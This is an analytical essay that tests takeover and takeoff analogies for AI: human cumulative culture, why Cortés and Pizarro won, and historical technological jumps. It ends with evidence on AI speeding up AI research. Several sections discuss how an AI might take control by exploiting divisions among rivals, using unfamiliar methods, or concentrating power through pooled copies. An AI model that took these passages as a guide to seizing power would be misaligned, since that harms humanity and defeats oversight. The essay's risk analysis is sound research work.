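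If so, natural selection favored culture well before the leap, which weakens the simplest version of Christiano's argument. His broader conclusion holds up fairly well, because while selection did favor tools and learning, progress seems to have come in many small steps, as he would expect from AI developers who aim at usefulness. He can also say that selection for using tools doesn't necessarily favor the ability to invent better ones. Much of this remains conjecture, as Key says repeatedly. Archaeologists can't tell whether a stronger thumb allowed people to make a new tool or evolved because they were already making it.

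Early toolmaking knowledge also seems to have lasted longer than Pope's account suggests. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the dates of the oldest well-known type of stone tool in Africa and found none long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make it. If parents were teaching children throughout, each generation kept what the last had learned for about two million years before tools became complex. But by Paige and Perreault's count, these tools were simple enough for individuals to invent alone, so people might have lost and rediscovered the knowledge many times without leaving a visible gap.

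### Animals that build on what others have learned

Until recently, many researchers thought only humans had cumulative culture, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the question as still open. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with other things parents pass on, such as chemical marks on genes. They concluded that some animals also accumulate changes and copy them accurately. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread from group to group and grow more complex over time, according to Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024).

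Morgan and Feldman then evaluated seven other ways in which human culture might be special and concluded that its open-ended range sets it apart. Morgan says on SciTechDaily that human culture "can accumulate but then it never has to stop". People can keep adding to what they know and apply it to almost anything, while a whale song can become only so complex.

If whales and chimpanzees can pass on learning and build on it, then passing on learning cannot be the whole explanation, which is a problem for Pope's account. The evidence fits Kulveit's view better, since he had argued that the gain was always available. Morgan and Feldman hypothesize that open-endedness has a basis in how individual humans think. This would bring something like the general intelligence that Yudkowsky emphasizes back into the explanation, but it doesn't imply that the change in thinking was sudden.

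Chimpanzee culture may be limited partly by social structure. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, found no evidence that chimpanzees build up tools, or sequences of tool use, with more than three to five parts. They attribute this more to dominance hierarchies than to poor imitation. A young chimpanzee can copy closely when an adult tolerates it nearby, as its mother does, but it can't safely sit and watch most others. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, whereas a hunter-gatherer may see more than 300. Hunter-gatherer families also move camp every 16 days on average, so people can combine ideas from different places.

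Migliano and Vinicius argue that this way of life came first and that natural selection then favored better teaching and copying. If they are right, a change in who could learn from whom started the leap, and better brains came later. That supports Vinding's view, but it also means that a population can become much more capable while its members stay almost the same, which is a reason for some concern about AI.

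### What could play the part of culture in AI

AI already has a good deal of what culture gave humans. A chemist needs years to train each student, but a company can quickly make exact copies of a model that knows chemistry. Models also begin with knowledge that people took thousands of years to write down. Pope is right that nobody can introduce this part of the gain a second time.

Unlike humans, AI has mostly lacked the ability to learn from its own experience and share the results. In 2023, Kulveit gave the example of a user who explains something new to GPT-4, then opens a new chat and finds that it has kept nothing. Mowshowitz cites a related point by the researcher Steven Byrnes, who said language models could not learn on their own as humans and AlphaZero do, but expected later ones to manage it. Developers have since added notes and memories that a model can consult in later sessions,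 but for both models and people, reading how to do something is different from having practiced it.

How much AI could still gain depends on how much of its experience it now fails to learn from. Suppose a developer uses as much computing power to run its models as to train them. If the models learned from everything they did as efficiently as in training, they would learn only twice as much in total, far short of Pope's factor of 100,000. The gain could be larger if experience is more useful than ordinary training data. A model at work encounters information that nobody has written down, including the knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI's spread from one industry to the next. If one copy could learn a firm's habits and pass on what it learned to every other copy, part of that delay would disappear.

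Pooling what they learn might also help AI copies in the way that moving between camps helped hunter-gatherers, but on a much larger scale. Each of a million copies could learn from all the others, while a person has a few hundred role models. But unlike hunter-gatherers from different places, identical copies start out knowing the same things and may make the same mistakes. They would have to do different work for some time before they had much to teach one another.

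AI research by AIs has no close counterpart in the human leap, because early humans could improve what they taught their children but not their children's brains. Pope and Mowshowitz agree that AIs doing AI research might produce a fast takeoff, so their dispute about evolution matters less here than measurements of how much AIs speed up research.

A company can keep the skills its models learn on its own computers and share them among the models' copies without giving rivals access. Pooling experience this way could therefore concentrate power even if it improved AI only gradually.

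### Evidence that could settle it

Ngo proposed a thought experiment to test Christiano's claim about evolution. In each generation, breeders would select the monkeys that had made the most progress toward a technological civilization. Christiano would expect the monkeys to improve much more smoothly than human ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly toward expecting a similar jump. The experiment would take far too long to run, so researchers have to rely on remains. Complex wooden tools much older than 600,000 years would show that cumulative culture existed for even longer without making anyone dominant. Ancient DNA could show whether genes that help with language and learning spread gradually or in a short burst, but Key notes that almost no DNA survives from the Stone Age.

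AI developers could get an answer about their own systems much sooner by having copies of a model learn from their work and pass on what they learned to new copies, over many rounds, and comparing them with copies that started fresh each round. If the copies that inherited knowledge soon stopped improving, their culture would be like that of whales and chimpanzees. If they kept improving, including at tasks they weren't trained for, the gain that culture gave humans would still be to come for AI. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would also test Yudkowsky's view, because he would expect small models to stop improving and slightly larger ones to continue.

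## Why small Spanish and Portuguese forces won, and where they failed

The conquest analogy also depends on why the conquistadors won, and historians have much more evidence about that than stone tools. Cortés and his men wrote letters and memoirs, and their allies and enemies left annals and painted histories. Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors' technology and experience. If he is right, an AI with a modest lead in both might repeat what they did. If the conquistadors won because of an epidemic, or because their allies did most of the fighting, we can learn much less from their victories about what a small force can do by itself.

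Many historians now reject the question the analogy starts from, which is how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) calls this question misleading and says scholars spent most of five centuries asking it. The newer books focus on why so many different groups joined forces, each for its own reasons.

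### Native allies

Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlán in 1521, according to the historian Matthew Restall in Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*. He adds that most of the attackers were Nahuas (speakers of the Aztecs' language) who had been Aztec subjects. The Aztecs had never conquered Tlaxcala, the best-known Spanish ally, so Tlaxcalans must have made up less than half of the army, though they were probably the largest single group.

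Tlaxcala's share was much larger at the start. According to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, 10,000 to 20,000 Tlaxcalans joined about 500 Spaniards in 1519, or 20 to 40 for every Spaniard. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo says the Tlaxcalans also supplied food, refuge, and knowledge of the country and of how its armies fought.

The alliance nearly didn't happen. Tlaxcala's army fought Cortés when he first arrived, and Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, thinks Cortés would inevitably have lost if the fighting had gone on. Cortés was soon down to about 250 Spaniards, some unfit to fight, with about ten wounded horses and fewer than a hundred native warriors. His supplies were running low and his men were close to mutiny.

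Tlaxcala stopped fighting the Spaniards for its own reasons. It was a confederation of four provinces, each with a king, and the two strongest were rivals. One had the main market, and the other controlled the army, which its king's son Xicotencatl commanded. After heavy losses and no decisive victory, the kings chose peace. Xicotencatl refused four orders to stop, and gave in only after the troops of one province and of a neighboring ally had left. Hassig warns that accounts of his defiance date from decades later, and that the Spaniards wrote about the war partly to win rewards from their king. But even by their own accounts, the Spaniards were in serious trouble when Tlaxcala offered peace.

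The Aztec empire was also easy to split. *The Aztec Empire*, a student's study of Aztec strategy by Gardiner, describes a loose system in which conquered city-states kept their own rulers and armies and paid tribute. Fear of Aztec retaliation and access to Aztec markets held it together. By the estimates Gardiner cites, the empire could call up 250,000 to 500,000 warriors in an emergency, but only about 43,000 after the Spaniards seized the emperor, Moctezuma, and his main allies abandoned him. This is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's figure of at least 80,000 defenders in the final siege, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Cities that changed sides also strengthened the attackers. When several lakeside towns did so, their war canoes helped cut the capital off from the food and drinking water it had to import.

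Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. Hassig concludes in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest* that it was more a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited, than a Spanish one. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education review of Restall's book, complains that he sometimes attacks straw men, because few readers still believe the crudest myths. That is a fair criticism of the book's tone, but it doesn't affect the evidence about who did the fighting.

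The siege shows how little control the Spaniards had over their allies. In a battle at the end of June 1521, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allied warriors then went home and returned only in July, when the defenders were retreating. About a thousand Spaniards were present when the city surrendered in August. According to Oxford University Press, two native city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were then in a position to dominate the region.

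Yet the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico for three centuries. Carballo argues that this happened because Tlaxcala and Spain had different ideas of what an alliance meant. Victors in the region usually demanded tribute and left the losers' politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was starting to rule its American territories directly. Tlaxcala had bargained for an equal share of the spoils, control of the city of Cholula and freedom from tribute, but Spanish officials later disowned the agreement. Tlaxcala still did better than most, keeping partial self-government for the rest of the century. The local war that the Spaniards had joined became a Spanish conquest over the following decades.

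### Disease

Smallpox reached Mexico about a year after Cortés did, with the Spanish force that came to arrest him in the spring of 1520. It broke out in Tenochtitlán in late October and lasted about sixty days. By one estimate, it killed 40 percent of the people in the area within a year. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, died of it after eighty days in power. It also killed Maxixcatl, a Tlaxcalan king and rival of Xicotencatl.

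Cortés's campaign lasted 28 months, and Tenochtitlán had no smallpox for the first 18. In that time he won over Tlaxcala and entered the city, so he did not need an epidemic to get that far. But he failed to hold the city before the epidemic and captured it afterwards. This doesn't prove that smallpox made the difference, because he also had ships and more allies the second time.

In Peru, an epidemic usually identified as smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir in about 1526, before the Spanish invaded. Two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war, which had only just ended when Pizarro arrived.

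Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, disagreed with Kokotajlo's essay, arguing that disease was the main cause in both places and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He pointed out that Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans were immune to the diseases Europeans brought, while Europeans died of malaria until they had quinine. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics.

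Kokotajlo replied that disease could not have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90 percent. If so, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent ten thousand times its size had still beaten one a thousand times its size. He also argued that the African example supports his case, because if illness kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there does not show that their weapons and experience were inadequate.

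Barnett answered that a society that has lost nine tenths of its people has practically ceased to exist, because nobody knows whose orders to follow. Another reader suggested that Barnett was assuming the society had lost at least 99.9 percent of its power. A 99.9 percent loss would cut the ratio from ten thousand to ten, which is about what Kokotajlo would have expected of the conquistadors anyway. If Barnett is right about this, their victory is not surprising.

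Mexico does not fit Barnett's assumption well. The death toll was probably closer to 40 percent than 90, the Aztecs chose another emperor after Cuitláhuac, and Tenochtitlán held out for eleven weeks under siege. Smallpox also killed people in the cities allied with Cortés, though it may have done more harm in the crowded capital. Barnett's objection is stronger for Peru. If the epidemic caused the civil war, it also created the divisions that Pizarro exploited, so we can't separate the effects of disease from those of politics.

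In response to the objection, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos, a caveat he later withdrew. Before withdrawing it, he wrote down predictions about what he would find in history books. He was 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without the disease. After reading, he judged that the chance was definitely above 10 percent and possibly above 50 percent.

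Writing the predictions down first was a good precaution, but Kokotajlo graded them himself, using William Prescott's history from the 1840s. Prescott told the conquests as the deeds of a few brave and resourceful Europeans, so anyone who reads him will find plenty of evidence of Spanish cunning. Dyck's review is largely about historians' efforts to escape the influence of that account. Kokotajlo later read two more books, but the caveat about relying on Prescott still seems right for Peru.

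### Steel, horses and ships

Kokotajlo's view that the conquistadors had only a modest technological advantage is hard to defend for weapons in the Americas. HistoryNet calls Spanish arms superior in virtually every category, since the Spanish used iron and steel against wood and stone, and cavalry against people who had never faced it. The Native American news outlet ICT reports that even Restall, who thinks the conquistadors get too much credit, names Spanish steel as one of three causes of the Aztecs' fall, along with disease and political rivalries. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay cited a military historian who considers Native American military technology "thousands of years behind" that of farming societies in the Old World.

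If the gap in weapons was that wide, the American conquests show what a small force can do with a very large advantage, but they are poor evidence that a modest advantage is enough.

Even with these weapons, Cortés was nearly defeated in Tlaxcala. In the first ambush there, the Spaniards killed 17 warriors and lost one man. At that rate, 500 Spaniards would have killed 8,500 warriors before they all died, which is fewer warriors than Tlaxcala soon lent them as allies. The ratio surely varied from battle to battle, but an army can be far better man for man and still lose. The Tlaxcalans could also shoot about six times as fast as Spaniards with guns and crossbows, so the Spaniards relied on accuracy. The Tlaxcalans attacked at night to take away that advantage, but horsemen broke up the attack.

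From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most important technology, followed by steel armor, steel weapons and guns. European infantry took centuries to learn to stop a cavalry charge, and the Aztecs never quite mastered the long pikes that might have stopped one. He thought ships might belong higher on the list, because Cortés's shipbuilder made a small fleet for the lake around Tenochtitlán. Gardiner gives more credit to canoes. Both sides kept fighting for the lake until the lakeside towns switched allegiance.

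Gardiner also argues that Spanish weapons mattered most for their political effect. Early Spanish victories made the Aztecs look beatable and gave their discontented subjects a new ally to join. On this view, a new weapon can help win a war by bringing other people into the fight, even if it couldn't win the war by itself.

The Spanish did not keep the advantage of surprise. R. Alan Covey's history of the fall of the Incas, one of the books Dyck reviews, describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

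### Experience of first contact

The best evidence that experience mattered comes from Peru. Kokotajlo read that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro past their forts, walked unarmed into his ambush, and kept obeying their emperor after Pizarro captured him.

The evidence from Mexico is weaker. Kokotajlo was surprised by how well the Aztecs gathered intelligence. Gardiner says they used merchants as spies, some of whom learned foreign languages and cut their hair to blend in. Messengers kept Moctezuma well informed as Cortés approached, so he knew a good deal about Cortés before letting him into the city. He may have had good reasons to let him in. Aztec emperors traditionally required unfriendly lords to attend their feasts, and even a victory over the Spaniards, if it came with heavy losses, might have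 encouraged his subjects to rebel.

Cortés claimed to have taken Moctezuma captive soon after arriving, but according to Gardiner, most scholars now see the following months as a truce. In Gardiner's account, the Spaniards seized Moctezuma only in 1520, while barricading themselves in a palace against the city's angry residents. Kokotajlo treated the kidnapping of emperors as a sign of skill that the local rulers could not match, but in Mexico it may have been an act of desperation.

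Inexperience probably hurt Tlaxcala more than it hurt Moctezuma. Tlaxcala's leaders had fought the Aztecs for decades and understood the war very well, but they misjudged what their Spanish allies would do after winning it. They had never met an empire that wanted to replace its subjects' religion and government.

### Expeditions that failed

Hernando de Soto's expedition to North America failed despite his experience and his men's steel weapons. He had been with Pizarro at the capture of the Inca emperor. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men, more than three times as many as Pizarro had in Peru, and over 200 horses. He used the method he knew, seizing local chiefs and demanding food and porters. He marched through what is now the southeastern United States for three years, found no empire, and died beside the Mississippi in 1542. About half of his men reached Mexico.

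Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, did even worse. He marched inland from the Florida coast with about 300 men in 1528. Four members of his expedition reached Mexico eight years later.

Two of the books that Dyck reviews describe further failures. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led an expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534. Many of the native people he forced to go with him died in the snow of the Andes, and he then found that another conquistador had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed a colony in Venezuela that lasted only from 1528 to 1556.

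Asked about failed conquistadors in 2020, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If only Cortés and Pizarro succeeded, the success rate was 14 to 25 percent. Kokotajlo's defense is that the others had no empire to conquer. That is mostly true, but it also means that the conquistadors' methods worked only against societies with a ruler whom people obeyed, a tribute system the conquistadors could take over, and neighbors or subjects who wanted that ruler gone.

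The Mapuche of southern Chile had no such ruler. The Spaniards founded a town in their territory in 1550, and three years later a Mapuche army killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. The army's leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and had learned how the Spaniards fought and handled horses. The Mapuche became skilled riders. In 1598 they killed another governor, and within a few years the Spaniards had lost seven towns. Spain accepted a frontier by treaty in 1641, and the Mapuche kept their independence until Chile conquered them in the 1880s. Epidemics killed many Mapuche too, so disease did not guarantee a Spanish victory.

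### Europeans in Asia, and Japan's escape

In 1521, the year Tenochtitlán fell, a fleet from Ming China drove the Portuguese from an anchorage near Guangzhou. The Chinese defeated a second Portuguese fleet the next year and soon copied the Portuguese cannon. The Portuguese got a permanent settlement at Macau in 1557, but they needed permission from Chinese officials and paid rent.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman regards this as typical. In his 2019 book *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans had no general military superiority over the large states of Asia. Their expeditions were small and often private, unlike the big, disciplined armies that many historians consider the source of European power. Europeans survived by deferring to stronger rulers and by operating at sea, where those rulers had little interest in competing. When they challenged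 those rulers instead, they usually lost. The English East India Company, for example, went to war with India's Mughal empire in the 1680s and had to ask the emperor for pardon and pay a fine.

Afonso de Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's only example of a conqueror who did not have an epidemic to help him. Sharman's argument makes him a weaker example, because he too operated by sea and took only ports. Local troops fought alongside him in many of his battles, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. He also did not fully carry out his plan to control the Indian Ocean's trade, because his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513.

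A later conquest without an epidemic took much more territory. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against about 50,000. He had secretly persuaded Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, to keep much of the army out of the battle, so divisions among the opponents were again crucial. A private company came to dominate a region of tens of millions of people. Plassey is better evidence for the conquest analogy than Afonso's career, but it took place more than 250 years after the Portuguese first sailed to India, so it doesn't suggest that such takeovers happen quickly.

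Japan is the best-known case of a country that caught up in time. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to its ports, Japan could not match their guns. Its government already knew from Dutch and Chinese traders that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War, and it signed unfavorable treaties rather than fight a war it would lose. Over the following decades Japan bought foreign ships, hired foreign instructors and sent students abroad, and it defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

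A comment under Kokotajlo's essay suggests that Japan stayed independent because it was not behind in experience or diplomacy, and adds that it did so without regime change. The first point is plausible, since Japan had China's example to learn from. The second is wrong, because the shogun's government, which ruled Japan when the ships arrived, fell in 1868.

Japan also had 42 years between the arrival of the ships and its victory over China, whereas Cortés took Tenochtitlán in little more than two. Foreigners were willing to sell Japan weapons and teach it to use them, and most of them wanted trade rather than territory. If technology advanced ten to a hundred times faster, as Kokotajlo imagines, a leading AI could make 42 years' worth of progress in five months to about four years. Others could keep up only if they had comparable AI of their own.

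### Taking a capital and controlling a country

In the Americas, the capital usually fell long before the invaders controlled the country. The table's last date for the Aztec lands marks the end of 26 more years of war in and around the former empire, which Oxford University Press counts as part of the conquest. The other final dates mark the fall of the last independent territory.

| People | Invasion or settlement began | Capital fell | Conquest ended | Years from start to end |
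|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs and their neighbors | 1519 | 1521 | 1547 | 28 |
| Incas | 1532 | 1533 | 1572 | 40 |
| Maya of Yucatán and northern Guatemala | 1527 | No single capital | 1697 | 170 |
| Mapuche | 1550 | No capital | 1880s | More than 330 |

The last Inca state, in the forests of Vilcabamba, survived for 39 years after the fall of Cuzco. The last Maya kingdom, on an island in Lake Petén Itzá, held out for 176 years after Tenochtitlán fell. The Aztec and Inca empires fell much faster than these smaller, scattered peoples, partly because an invader who captured the center could use the existing officials and tribute.

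Kokotajlo argues that long resistance matters less than it seems to, because the important date is when people can no longer drive the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come decades later. This is a sensible way to apply the history to AI, since humanity could lose control long before an AI had taken over every country. But that date is hard to establish even in hindsight. The Incas besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, three years after losing the city, and might have won. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya first allied with the Spaniards and then rose against them twice, the second time between 1533 and 1535. People who had helped the invaders could still turn against them years later, though neither the Incas nor the Kaqchikel succeeded.

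### Which causes could apply to AI

Division among opponents is the cause most likely to apply to AI. Governments and companies already compete over AI, and one of them might repeat Tlaxcala's mistake of helping a powerful outsider defeat a rival. But the world has no single emperor or tribute system for an AI to capture. That makes it more like the Maya kingdoms than the Aztec empire, and a takeover of one country might leave the others free to fight back. However, countries today depend on shared computer networks, which the Maya kingdoms did not.

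An AI might also use methods so unfamiliar that people would not recognize its first moves as an attack, just as the Incas did not expect an ambush at a diplomatic meeting. The Mapuche learned to fight Spanish cavalry within a few years, but an AI might invent new methods faster than people could learn to counter them. However, people build AI systems and can test them beforehand, whereas nobody in Mexico could study Cortés before he landed.

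Immunity to disease is a less useful comparison. An AI cannot catch smallpox, so its immunity would be even better than the Spaniards'. But the Spaniards brought the epidemic by accident, while an AI would have to create one or wait for one. If an AI could make a disease that disabled most of humanity, its advantage would be more than modest. Barnett was right to treat this as a separate danger.

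An AI would also lack the overseas support that the conquistadors had. Cortés landed with about 500 soldiers, and by one estimate he lost more than 860 Spaniards while fleeing from Tenochtitlán to Tlaxcala. He still had an army because he had taken over the one sent to arrest him. More men and supplies kept arriving, and Gardiner reports that the Spanish force eventually numbered in the thousands. This counts against Kokotajlo's claim that the conquests happened more or less without overseas support. Nobody in Mexico could attack the ports in Cuba and Spain that the ships came from. An AI could copy itself, but people could cut off the computers and electricity the copies would need, unless the AI had powerful human protectors.

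The history therefore supports a narrower claim than Kokotajlo's. A small group of outsiders can change the outcome of a war between much larger groups, and may end up ruling all of them. Neither Mexico nor Peru shows that such a group can win with a modest advantage when its opponents are healthy and united.

A complete list of European expeditions between 1492 and 1800, with each force's size, target and result, could change this assessment. If most small expeditions that reached a large state conquered it, Cortés and Pizarro would look less lucky. Better death counts for individual Mexican cities would also help. If Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco lost as many people to smallpox as Tenochtitlán did, the epidemic probably did not decide which side won. Kokotajlo suggested checking whether small bands of outsiders took over parts of Europe after the Black Death, and predicted that they mostly had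 not. If they had, disease would explain more of the conquistadors' success. The best evidence for his original claim would be a case in which a few hundred outsiders quickly conquered a large state without a new disease, much better weapons or a large army of local allies.

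## Sudden jumps, slow spread and lasting leads in technology and in AI

Researchers have already collected rough systematic data on technologies, of the kind that would also help with conquests. They have measured how often technologies improve suddenly, how long they take to spread, and how long the first country to have one stays ahead of the next. A sudden jump in AI would fit the evolution analogy, and a slow spread would fit the technology analogy. A lasting lead would give a small group time to seize power, as Cortés did.

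### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020, is the largest attempt to count discontinuities. The researchers, who included Kokotajlo, collected examples of inventions that seemed sudden, such as the cotton gin. They looked for historical data on something each invention changed, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and found 38 trends in about 21 areas.

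The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, a hundred years of progress has taken five years, so the new record is 95 years early. They counted a jump as large if it was more than a hundred years. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out, since a record can easily seem early if the older figures are sparse or erratic.

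*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced large, clear jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends studied had at least one such jump. An average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of one each year, or just under 10 percent each century.

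These rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for discontinuous ones. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, counts 12 with "big" discontinuities. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8 percent rather than 32 percent.

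Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic modern example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts calculates that they arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend.

Such figures depend on the growth curve one assumes. Going from half to twice the power of TNT takes two doublings, and going from twice to 4,500 times takes about eleven more. At two doublings per thousand years, the second jump represents roughly 5,600 years of progress. If explosives had instead gained the same amount of power every year, it would represent about three million years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years early if ships were growing exponentially.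 But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that fits them it was only 11 or 13 years early.

Whether a technology counts as a sudden jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross, but a ship was quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

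Some jumps happened because gradual progress crossed a threshold. Airplanes improved from 1903 onward, but they didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When two British airmen made the crossing in 1919, they traveled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace thinks somebody watching rockets improve could have predicted that the first intercontinental missiles would bring a similar jump. AI could also seem to jump if people won't let it work alone until it reaches a certain level of reliability.

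Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds for AI, people who see a sudden jump should expect faster progress afterward, rather than a pause while the old trend catches up.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

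Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because slightly worse AI will come first and will already matter a great deal. He thinks this kind of reasoning has an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He has said he would be largely persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were as strong as those that nuclear weapons would be a sudden leap.

Grace lists four things that may have made nuclear weapons different. They used a new source of energy, physicists realized late that they were possible, they needed a critical mass of material, and the Manhattan Project suddenly spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on them. Sudden spending on that scale can hardly cause a surprise in AI, because Alphabet alone plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI. A late discovery is still possible if researchers have overlooked a much better method.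 The critical mass is the closest parallel, because Yudkowsky expects AI self-improvement to have a similar threshold.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky uses Fermi's reactor and the Wright brothers' airplane as counterexamples. Slightly worse reactors came before Fermi's, but their reactions died out, and slightly worse airplanes stayed on the ground. A slightly worse version of a technology can therefore be almost worthless if it falls just short of a threshold.

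The first airplane that flew had little practical value, and airlines became important only after decades of further improvement. Fermi's first reactor produced hardly any useful power. Yudkowsky's examples show that a machine can suddenly begin to work, but a fast takeoff would also require the machine to be very powerful soon afterward, as the atomic bomb was.

*Foom and doom 1*, an essay that takes the possibility of a sudden breakthrough in AI seriously, concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with enormous profits at stake. The exceptions it lists include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its weight where the batter hits the ball. People could have made both much earlier. These examples give some support to Christiano's view, since far fewer people were trying to improve suitcases than are now trying to improve AI.

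Weaker AI systems have come first and found buyers, as Christiano expected. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, when its models still could not do most jobs. This counts against the prediction that AI will earn almost nothing until it takes over. But world output has not yet come close to doubling in four years, so by Christiano's measure the takeoff has not begun and its speed is still unknown.

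### Jumps in AI's abilities

AI Impacts studied two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of programs that label images. Neither trend jumped ahead by ten or more years' worth of progress. The chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. But both trends track programs built for one task, and Yudkowsky expects a jump in general intelligence.

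AI scores on tests of reasoning have risen faster. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

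Going from almost nothing to a perfect score in eight months looks like a discontinuity. AI Impacts' method can't confirm that it was one, because nobody had given the test to earlier models, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. Percentage scores can also make steady progress look sudden. For example, if the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise by the same factor every month, a model that starts at 1 percent and reaches 79 percent after eight months would score about 8 percent after three months and 29 percent after five.

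On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test, the best scores rose from 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8 percent for Astra in November 2026. By the same calculation, the odds rose about half as fast as on ARC-AGI-3. The faster rise on ARC-AGI-3 might mean that AI progress is speeding up, or only that developers learned to prepare for such tests. Scores also depend heavily on the software around a model. The adapted setup added almost 30 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model.

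### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A self-improving AI is the most likely source of a much larger jump. AI companies already use AI in much of their research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, some observers expect this to lead to full automation and very rapid progress, while others see it as a mundane extension of the software that researchers have always used.

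Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report that Google DeepMind published in October on one of its new models. Its first finding about AI research is that AI has not significantly accelerated the process as a whole. The Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the details. The company interviewed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's working code, but people still had to correct or contribute to about 88 percent of changes. The share of changes that engineers handed over completely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

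A calculation shows why so much AI-written code might speed up research so little. If all code changes take equal work, and the 11.9 percent that agents make alone take no human time, engineers could make only about 14 percent more changes with the same effort. If agents made half of the changes alone, engineers could make twice as many, and at 90 percent they could make ten times as many. Gradual automation might therefore have little visible effect for years and then a very large one. If the agents' share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points, they will make all the changes in about eight years. If it keeps growing by the same factor, they will do so in about two.

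Writing code is also only part of the work. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that in 2025 the AI agent AlphaEvolve made one key component of Gemini 23 percent faster. Google DeepMind reported at the time that this cut the model's total training time by 1 percent, because the component accounted for only a small part of that time.

The company also tracks its models with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 after. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

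Only weeks later, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed the Gemini 4 models' faster releases and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop later AI. He did not explain how Google does this. Xataka reports that he also credited investments and decisions the company had made six or seven months earlier, and insisted there had been no big, sudden change.

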